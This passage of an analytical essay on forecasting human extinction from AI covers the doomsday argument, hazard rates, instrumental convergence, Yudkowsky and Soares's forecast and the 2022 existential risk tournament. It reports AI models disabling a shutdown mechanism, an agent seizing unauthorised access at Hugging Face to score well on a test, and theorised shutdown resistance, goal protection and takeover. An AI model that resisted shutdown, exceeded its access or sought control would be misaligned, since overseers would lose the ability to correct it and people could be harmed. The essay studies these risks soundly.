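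Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that the doomsday argument has a poor record. In a population of 1,000, if every person guesses that the total is at most twice their own rank, 501 are right and 499 are wrong. Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, replied that they had chosen a guess that should be right only about half the time under the argument. If everyone guesses three times their rank instead, two-thirds are right. Others object that a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom answered that 90 percent of all humans will be right if everyone assumes that they are not in the first tenth. That defends the argument on average, but it still misleads people who live early in a long history, and we want to know whether we are among them.

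A more serious objection is that our existence is evidence too. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, because more observers mean more chances for any one of us to exist. In Bostrom's example, this multiplies the odds on 200 trillion people, rather than 200 billion, by a thousand. Updating on our birth rank then divides those odds by a thousand, so the probability of the smaller total returns to 5 percent.

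Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, gave the example of a touring musician who wakes up in a hotel room with no memory of who he is. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, and they each spend three times as many nights in hotels as the one-hit wonders. He should therefore give himself an even chance of a lasting career rather than one in four. Similarly, anyone who imagines having forgotten their place in history should become more optimistic about humanity's future, and remembering their birth rank only removes that added optimism.

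The self-indication assumption, however, favours theories with huge populations so strongly that a philosopher could use it to settle questions in cosmology without astronomical observations. Bostrom told Hanson in 1998 that he had once thought the objection based on this assumption refuted the doomsday argument, but that it had run into big problems, one of them with infinite populations.

Knowing about distant aliens can also cancel the shift. If we knew there were a million civilisations of 200 billion people and a million of 200 trillion, we would be far more likely to find ourselves in a large one, and learning that our birth rank is early would only offset that higher probability. Merely suspecting that aliens exist, without knowing how many of their civilisations are large, does not cancel the shift. Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, found it very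 strange that our future should depend on places with which we cannot communicate.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen accepts that birth rank is no evidence of doom, but he bases a version of the doomsday argument on importance instead. If people alive now can decide whether humanity survives a uniquely dangerous period, they will be among the most important people ever to live, unless the species ends soon and leaves few others to compare them with. In *Doomsday rings twice*, he gets the same shift from 5 to 98 percent and argues that the self-indication assumption does not prevent it. One way to avoid the conclusion is to be much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

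Bostrom's figures of 5 percent and 98 percent apply to the same world with the same dangers. They differ only because of a disagreement about how to reason, which no research on asteroids or AI would settle.

### Whether posthumans are observers of our kind

The doomsday argument needs a stable reference class, and a singularity might produce minds that do not clearly belong to the same class as us. To see how much this matters, suppose that 200 billion biological humans will live whatever happens, followed by no one in the first possible future and by 199.8 trillion digital minds in the second. As before, we start with a probability of 5 percent for the first future and 95 percent for the second.

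If digital minds belong to the reference class, the class has 200 billion members in a future without digital successors and 200 trillion in a future with them, and the probability of the future without them rises from 5 percent to 98 percent. If digital minds do not belong, the class has 200 billion members in both futures, so our birth rank is equally likely in each and the probability stays at 5 percent. The argument still suggests that the number of future biological humans will not be vastly larger than the number who have already lived, but biological humans might stop appearing because they turned into something else.

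Bostrom discussed this "metamorphosis" reading with Hanson on the Extropians mailing list in August 1998. He suspected that it was a viable but not obvious alternative to doom, and warned that it was bad news for people who hoped to reach the posthuman world. If biological and post-biological minds belong to the same reference class, Bostrom wrote, then finding that you are biological indicates that post-biological minds will not vastly outnumber biological ones.

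Hanson worried about bias in choosing the reference class. He noted that people who consider themselves educated tend to define "educated" as having at least as much education as they have. Humans might similarly define "creatures like us" as anything nearly as intelligent as we are, or more so. He built a toy model with a few slots in space and time, each of which can hold a monkey, a human, a posthuman or dead rock. An observer knows that she is a human at the third of five time steps. That leaves three equally likely histories: humans die out at once, humans spread and then die out, or humans spread and become posthuman. The doomsday reasoner divides each history's probability by the number of observers in it.

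| Who is in the class | Observers in the three histories | Chance that humans die out at once | Chance of a posthuman future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1, 3, 3 | 60% | 20% |
| Humans and posthumans | 1, 3, 7 | 68% | 10% |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 8, 6, 10 | 32% | 26% |
| No sampling from a class | – | 33% | 33% |

Hanson gave 72 percent for the class of humans and posthumans, but his own fractions work out to 68 percent. Including posthumans in the class halves the chance that any posthumans will exist. Including monkeys as well makes the future look better than the human-only class does, because a history in which humans die out early still contains many monkeys.

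Leslie thought that we could count descendants with godlike intelligence as human or not, depending on which future we wanted to know about. In 1996, he also thought there was little chance of moving human thought into machines that people would call human in the next few centuries. Bostrom pointed out that many people who had studied the matter disagreed. He also denied that we are free to choose whom to count. If the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA die out exactly when the human species does, a forecaster who samples from that class gets a different date for the end than one who samples from all humans, although both are forecasting the same event.

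Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thought the doomsday argument's biggest problem was its dependence on the choice of reference class. If our descendants colonise the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains, and the computers disqualify them from the class, the argument might not count against colonisation. Mogensen is less troubled, because every inference from frequencies requires sorting cases into classes, and we do not give up induction for that reason. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, compared birth rank with latitude. He was born at about 56° north, and he can use his position among Scots, Britons or Europeans to make a separate, valid estimate of each group's size.

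In the newest treatment, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) tried to explain why the choice of reference class seems to matter. They imagined a woman called Alice who knows that she was born in Wales but does not know the population of any country. Her birthplace is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of whatever group she compares them with. If the only other country is the United States and she considers every split of the population equally likely, her probability that Wales has more people rises from one half to three quarters. Widening the group to the United Kingdom and North America seems to change the result, but the Welsh share of the wider group equals the British share of that group multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, so her evidence bears on both. They concluded that the reference class does not affect substantive conclusions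 as long as it is large enough for the question.

Applied to the future, their reasoning means that we can use a class of only humans to estimate the number of humans, but to estimate whether digital minds will outnumber us, we have to include digital minds. This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of class is arbitrary. It also makes the metamorphosis reading less comforting, since we cannot learn that a digital future is likely by leaving digital minds out of the class. It does not settle whether we should treat ourselves as sampled from a class at all, and for people who accept the self-indication assumption, the shift still cancels.

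We also don't have to decide first whether digital minds would be conscious. Brewer and colleagues noted that the same reasoning works for rocks, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues noted that a machine estimating extinction rates might have to correct for selection just as we do. Whether digital minds belong in the reference class is a separate question from whether their existence would count as humanity's survival. Someone who counts a vast digital civilisation as survival but excludes its minds from the reference class faces no doomsday argument against it.

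### How much depends on the later hazard

Suppose humanity has a 5/6 chance of surviving this century, and everyone agrees on that. Suppose also that the hazard then settles at a constant level for the next 10,000 centuries, or a million years.

| Later risk per century | Chance of surviving the 10,000 later centuries | Chance of surviving the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | 0.004% |
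| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 82% |

If survival through this century were certain, each total would rise by only a fifth. Lowering the later risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the total by about twenty thousand. Yet the forecast for surviving this century is 83 percent in every row, and even after ten more centuries the first row is less than one percentage point behind the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a probability of avoiding extinction means little without a stated time period, and the table shows how much the period can matter.

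Natural history does not show which row is correct. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per century is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is consistent with the 200,000-year record. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per century is 1 in ten million a year, about eleven times lower than the strictest limit from the record of *Homo*. Natural risk may be that low, since mass extinctions have come only about once every 30 million years. But a civilisation's total risk could be as low as the third row only if the risk from its own technology were also that low.

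Bostrom gave reasons to expect a low hazard rate after the transition, such as superintelligent planning and colonies on many planets, but the rate could also keep rising. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy in which AI speeds up growth and nobody reduces the danger. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a fixed amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. If the risk per century starts near zero and rises by one in a million each century, humanity has a 99.5 percent chance of surviving 100 centuries, a 61 percent chance of surviving 1,000, and less than a one in a billion billion chance of surviving 10,000.

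Any constant hazard, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls quickly enough that its total over all future time is finite. For example, if the hazard is 1 in 1,000 in the first century after a transition and halves every century, the total is 1 in 500, and the chance of never going extinct is 99.8 percent.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of extinction per century is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The forecaster should average the chances of survival under each risk, which gives about 38 percent for the whole period, nearly all of it from the safer case. Averaging the risks instead gives about 1 in 2,000 per century and a survival chance of 0.5 percent. That is a mistake because the forecaster believes the world is either dangerous or safe, not moderately dangerous.

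A short survival record after a transition would not help much in estimating the new extinction risk. People living then would need a record of about 230,000 years to exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century at the one-in-ten level, using the same method as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

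## Predicting what a more intelligent agent will bring about

Although we have no record of human survival in a world run by superintelligent machines, we can still reason about what such machines would try to do. People who reason this way mostly accept that they cannot predict the machines' specific actions, but they claim to know something about the results, which are all a survival forecast needs.

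### Who wins the game

The usual example is chess. A club player playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, knows that she will lose, but she does not know what moves it will make. If she did, she could play as well as it does.

The Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, puts a number on this. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

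E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. With a lead of 400 points A expects about 0.91, and with a lead of 800 points

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)) ≈ 0.99

Over a hundred games, an 800-point rating lead in chess could mean 99 wins and a loss, or 98 wins and two draws. Stockfish leads a club player by much more than that.

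A chess player facing an opponent of her own strength can guess many of the moves but not the result. She can guess fewer moves when she plays the engine Stockfish, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. If other contests work the same way, people who cannot follow a superintelligence's thinking might still know how a conflict with it would end.

We cannot make that forecast with the formula, because ratings come from the results of earlier games and humanity has never had a contest with a superintelligence. Someone who relies on the chess argument has to estimate the rating gap on other grounds and also show that there would be a contest at all.

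### Why nobody can name the moves

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) turned the club player's problem into a proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, and so would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

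Yampolskiy concludes only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even knowing its final goals. He accepts that people can do better than random guessing. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict Stockfish's move when it has only one way out of check. Even someone who predicted 99 of every 100 moves would not contradict him.

The proof also allows slow predictions, but they would usually come too late to be useful, as with Sullivan's argument from the theory of computation. More importantly, the proof does not cover predictions of outcomes. A person can know that Stockfish will win without being able to play like Stockfish, so predicting the win creates no contradiction.

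Yampolskiy finds further support in computer science. Rice's theorem rules out any method that could decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, though engineers can still prove things about particular programs. Stephen Wolfram argued that we can find out what some complex programs do only by running them. But Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes of this kind become predictable at a coarser level that omits small details. Whether any humans are alive is a very coarse fact about the future, so it may be predictable even if the details are not.

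The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know what it would do on each turn. Yampolskiy writes that they could predict only that it would try to win, and it did. He thinks developers of general AI are in exactly the same situation. But Deep Blue's developers had written its aim into the program, while anyone forecasting the effects of a superintelligence has to learn its aim some other way.

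### Values as destinations

Bostrom's track hypothesis of 1998 was an attempt to predict what a superintelligence would bring about. Bostrom argued that people can influence the values of the first superintelligences, because people will create them or turn into them. A superintelligence would have no reason to give up its most basic values, since the urge to rebel and find a worthier purpose is at most a feature of human psychology. With very advanced technology, it could move the world towards whichever state contains the most of what it values. Bostrom called each such state an attractor. We could list the likely attractors by listing the values that the most influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence appears.

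A forecaster can turn this into a calculation without predicting a single action. The chance of survival is the sum, over the possible values v, of

P(v) × P(humans survive, given v)

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the superintelligence values human survival, in which case humans have a 95 percent chance of surviving. Otherwise it values something unrelated to humans, and their chance is 10 percent. Their overall chance of survival is then 35.5 percent. If their chance under an indifferent superintelligence were 60 percent instead, the overall chance would be 70.5 percent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how likely humans are to survive a superintelligence that is indifferent to them.

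Bostrom said little about that case. He found a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to see why anybody would build one. He accepted that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but thought that would take a serious mistake. This is less reassuring now than it was in 1998, because developers shape modern AI systems by training them on examples and feedback, and a system can acquire unintended values this way without anyone making an obvious mistake.

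A superintelligence with the values its creators intended could also be fatal to humanity. Bostrom asked what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible, and he admitted that this sort of question might be hard to answer. Human bodies are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a superintelligence that pursued its creators' wish for a happy universe might replace humans.

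### Means that suit many ends

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) proposed a way to forecast the behaviour of a machine whose goals we do not know. He started with a robot built to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better, and to protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if the goal were changed. It has these reasons even though nobody programmed them into it. Omohundro argued that almost any goal provides the same reasons, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act on them unless their designers take steps to prevent it.

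*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) develops two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources among these means.

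To get from there to human extinction takes several steps:

1. A superintelligence might have almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives it reasons to acquire resources and to prevent interference.
3. Humans use resources and might interfere.
4. Unless its goal gives enough weight to human survival, it therefore has reasons to get rid of us.
5. It would be able to act on those reasons.

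This argument fills the gap in the track hypothesis by implying that humans would do badly under an indifferent superintelligence. But we still cannot use it to predict what the superintelligence would do. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might find ways of pursuing these means that do not readily occur to us.

A toy example shows why the convergence might occur. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a 90 percent chance of preferring to stay on. With k later options, the probability is k/(k + 1). *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves much more general results of this kind.

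### Objections to instrumental convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the thesis using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He assumed that an agent's basic desires are random and asked which choices a rational agent would then tend to make. He found a bias towards keeping one's desires, which is on Bostrom's list, but not towards the list's other items, such as acquiring resources. He also found biases towards leaving less to chance and having more choices later. Gallow concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

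One source of the trouble is that the 90 percent in the toy example depends on what counts as a single outcome, which somebody has to decide. If the agent could choose among nine ways of being switched off and cared about the differences between them, it would be as likely to choose one of those as to stay on.

Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) contains what amounts to a reply. Tarsney agreed that we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants, and that this limits how much the thesis can predict. But he argued that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That seems right, because an agent in control of nearly everything can bring about nearly any outcome it likes. So the argument is strongest for a superintelligence that could take over, and much weaker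 for one that could gain only a little extra influence.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) disputed the claim about preserving goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argued that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. A defender of the thesis can answer that the agent decides whether to give up the goal while it still has it. A machine that wants many paperclips to exist next year can predict today that there will be fewer if it stops wanting them. This answer works for goals about the future state of the world, but less well for an agent that only wants to behave in a certain way at each moment.

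A more practical objection is that nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. Developers train systems to be helpful and to accept correction, and a theorem about random goals cannot prove that this training will fail. The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2025, Palisade Research gave AI models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through, and some of the models disabled the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models stopped doing so once the instructions clearly gave priority to allowing the shutdown, which suggests that confusion explained much of the behaviour. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better example of convergence, since it seized unauthorised access to do well on a test. But its goal was narrow, and we can learn little from the case about what a system would do if it could gain lasting control.

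Even a machine that wants more resources might not want the ones humans use. In 1998 Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might occupy some niche that people hardly use, and pointed out that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth. Vinge also found coexistence plausible, and imagined superintelligences preferring the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that there might, unfortunately, still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains". Even if most of the machines left, one capable group that stayed behind could be enough to kill us.

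A civilisation spread across the solar system would give up little by sparing us, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky has replied that billionaires do not hand out money to strangers just because the sum is tiny compared with their wealth. Both points are correct, so the outcome depends largely on whether the machine cares about humans slightly or not at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that slight concern is quite possible. Instrumental convergence cannot settle whether a machine would have it, because it concerns the means an agent seeks and not what it values for its own sake.

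### Extinction as an easy call

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) made the most confident forecast of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They distinguish easy calls from hard ones. If somebody drops an ice cube into hot water, nobody can predict where a particular molecule will end up, but everybody knows that the ice will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that extinction would happen, but a hard call when and how. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, gives no firm date either. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but says it would be only moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away.

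Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand the results well enough to choose what the systems want. Training rewards certain behaviour, but the wants it produces can lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. Evolution, for example, gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and humans later invented sweeteners that provide almost none. They think a superintelligence would similarly have strange wants, and that it could satisfy them best in a world without us. They tell a detailed story of how extinction might happen, but their forecast does not depend on it.

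That is legitimate, but a forecaster who does not know the path needs a reason to think that most paths lead to the same place. For the ice cube, physics provides a reason, since far more arrangements of the molecules in hot water are liquid than frozen, and people have also seen a lot of ice melt. For superintelligence, the corresponding reason is that far more possible goals leave no room for humans than leave room for them. This too is a counting argument, and it works only if training is not much better than chance at picking out the rare good goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares's critics dispute.

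In a rebuttal reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the AI company Mechanize called the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The charge that the book's forecast is unfalsifiable has some force. If a machine would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then good behaviour by weaker systems cannot count for much against the forecast. The forecast could still be true, but being hard to test is a good reason not to be very confident either way.

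Other reviewers also thought the book too confident. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* describes Yudkowsky as hard to dismiss, and Kraus (2025) makes a similar complaint about the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected to treating extinction as nearly as obvious as a human losing to Stockfish at chess. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to that review and praised it as substantive and made in good faith.

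Being as confident of extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares are may require near-certainty about each step leading to it. If extinction required five independent steps, each with a probability of 80 percent, its probability would be about 33 percent. For extinction to be 95 percent likely, each step would need a probability of about 99 percent. In their defence, the steps are probably not independent, and there may be several routes to extinction, so blocking one would leave the others open. But anyone who thinks training has even a 20 percent chance of producing a machine that values humans cannot consistently describe extinction as an easy call.

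### Where the chess comparison fails

We know Stockfish's goal, and the rules of chess make it exactly opposed to its opponent's. A superintelligence might be just as good at achieving its goals, but we could infer nothing about our survival from that unless we also knew what those goals were. A forecaster who says that the machine "wins" assumes the conflict that the argument is supposed to establish.

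Chess players also start with equal forces. If Stockfish had only its king, it could not beat a beginner, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. The first superintelligence might start with little control over the physical world and depend on people for electricity and repairs. How long that would last depends on facts about the world that a rating gap does not measure.

In some games, extra intelligence stops helping. A careful child never loses at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence. Computers have produced tables of perfect play for every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, so a person who reaches a drawn ending and follows the tables cannot lose to any opponent. Some human defences may be equally secure, but nobody has shown that all the important ones are.

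Another difference makes the comparison too optimistic. Chess has fixed rules that both players know, so even a move the club player overlooked must be a legal one, while people know only some of the rules of the real world. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. The people who built it would be surprised when cold air came out, because they would not know the relationship between pressure and temperature that makes it work. Yampolskiy quotes a similar comparison, that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth even though both sides were human.

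These differences shift the forecast in different directions. A superintelligence might have no quarrel with us, or might start in a weak position, but it might also have options we have never imagined. Together, the differences are a reason for a less extreme forecast than the Elo formula's 0.99, and they leave the direction of the forecast open to argument.

### Limits that bind every mind

Nielsen proposed in 1998 to approach the problem by working out what no mind could do. He was answering what he called the defeatist hypothesis, that technology will eventually allow everything the laws of physics allow, so predictions are pointless. He replied that even if the first part is true, we still have to find out what those laws allow, and we can learn a lot about that in advance.

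His best example was the no-cloning theorem, which shows that no device can make perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. Two groups of researchers noticed it in 1982, although the proof uses only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Another example was the ban on faster-than-light signals, which special relativity supports because such signals would allow communication with the past. He also used a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Researchers have proved that it has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer, and that fairly small cases would need impractical amounts of time and memory.

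These limits still hold, and they would apply to a superintelligence. Vinge had once suggested that after a singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success, but he conceded that Nielsen had given clear examples of unattainable ones. The physical limits, however, depend on our theories being right. New experiments could not overturn a purely mathematical theorem about Succinct Circuit Value, but the no-cloning theorem would no longer apply to the physical world if quantum mechanics turned out to be wrong in the relevant way.

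### A conjectured limit that failed

Nielsen noted that computer scientists had settled almost none of the big questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Without proofs, they relied on conjectures. What happened to one of these in October 2026 shows that forecasters can rely on conjectures much less than on theorems.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables or their opposites and requires at least one of them to be true. The solver has to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. If it is true, better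 methods could reduce the exponent, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to n.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains the result that overturned it. OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

Here O(...) means "at most a constant times". Since √(log n) eventually outgrows log log n, the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model also refuted it, using a method that counts the solutions as well.

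Experts had been sensibly cautious about such conjectures. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in several of them, including a stronger version of this hypothesis, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them soon. Nobody did for ten years. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why he believed three such conjectures. His reasons were his own opinion and that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and he wished for something stronger. AI systems have since refuted all three, though they also proved a fourth conjecture that he favoured.

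The failure of many clever people to do something is evidence that it is impossible, but it partly reflects the limits of people. It is therefore much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence, a different kind of mind, could do. Someone who argued in 2025 that a superintelligence could never solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps would have had the support of most experts.

But the same person would have been almost entirely right about practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the fastest version of OpenAI's method tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Another conjecture on Gasarch's list concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the old method takes about n² steps and the new one about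 n^1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves less than 2 percent on a list of a billion numbers. Conjectures of this kind have therefore been poor guides to what is possible in principle but much better guides to what real computers can do.

AI has also proved new limits. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that the fastest known method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers improved to about n^2.25 steps in October 2026. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do it with fewer than n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions. Gasarch wrote that he had never imagined anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. But the proof covers only methods built from the four operations of arithmetic, and a method that works directly on the binary digits might still be faster. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports another new limit that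 applies only to algebraic calculations and leaves the more famous question of P versus NP open. So a forecaster who relies on a theorem has to check that it covers every method a superintelligence could use.

Expert judgement is not much help in predicting AI's next result either. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but within five years it was finding proofs itself. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, though he still believed it would not settle P versus NP on its own. AI still had clear limits, since OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

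For forecasts of survival, the main weakness of Nielsen's approach is that even a limit we are certain of rarely favours either survival or extinction. A superintelligence would not need to copy quantum states or send signals faster than light to kill everyone or to protect us. An engineered disease or a nuclear war, for example, would violate no theorem. The speed of light is an exception, because it could give distant people, though not those on Earth, time to prepare for a danger spreading from Earth. If the danger spread at half the speed of light, a colony 100 light-years away would receive the news after 100 years and have another 100 to prepare. If it spread at 99 percent of the speed of light, the colony would have about one year.

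## Expert and tournament forecasts of extinction

Most published probabilities of extinction from AI come from asking people. A person can weigh growth curves, survival records and arguments about a machine's goals together, even though no formula combines them. Readers then have to decide whose judgement to trust, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

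The most elaborate attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, 32 of them in AI and the rest in nuclear war, biological risk, climate change or long-run risk in general.

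Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of another mixed team. They could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

The organisers could not check forecasts for 2050 or 2100 against events, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Those who predicted best earned more. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote, recommends such methods because feedback on existential risk comes too slowly for an ordinary tournament. If participants expect one another to try hard to find the truth, they can best predict the others' answers by trying to find it too. But a participant who expects the others to share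 a mistake scores better by predicting that mistake.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median expert put the chances by 2100 at 20 percent for a catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent.

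The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published these medians, in which the experts are the AI specialists only:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
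| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Participants with low estimates often argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and others doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down isolated tribes. Participants with higher estimates replied that it might not need to, since it could make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other aim.

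These forecasts stop at 2100, but a survey after the tournament extended to 2200. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster then put the chance of extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the median AI expert put it at 6 percent and 7 percent. Going by these medians, superforecasters expected most of the risk to come after 2100, while experts expected most of it before. These estimates are the closest the tournament came to a hazard rate after a singularity.

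Hadshar and the institute observe that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, when they assumed AGI. However, the question that assumed AGI asked about extinction without specifying a cause. The answers for 2100, 1 percent from superforecasters and 6 percent from experts, are the same as each group's median for extinction from all causes without that assumption. The comparison therefore does not show that assuming AGI made either group more worried.

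### Why the two groups stayed apart

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasion. Some participants later blamed the format. By the time the two groups met, people had been working for months and were running out of energy, and they could argue about difficult subjects only in comment threads. Better conversations might have brought the groups closer, but we cannot tell from this experiment how much.

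The experts may also have been unrepresentative. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about existential risk. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were especially open to strange ideas. If so, the experts' median would be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, though that would not show which group was right.

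The wording of a question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even a hundredfold effect would exceed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. An estimate that changes this much with the wording is unlikely to reflect a settled belief.

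Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another. Many of them had discussed forecasts together for years, so their scores may reflect familiarity as much as insight into the future.

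### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with AI's results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these four results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and AI experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3 percent and 8.6 percent.

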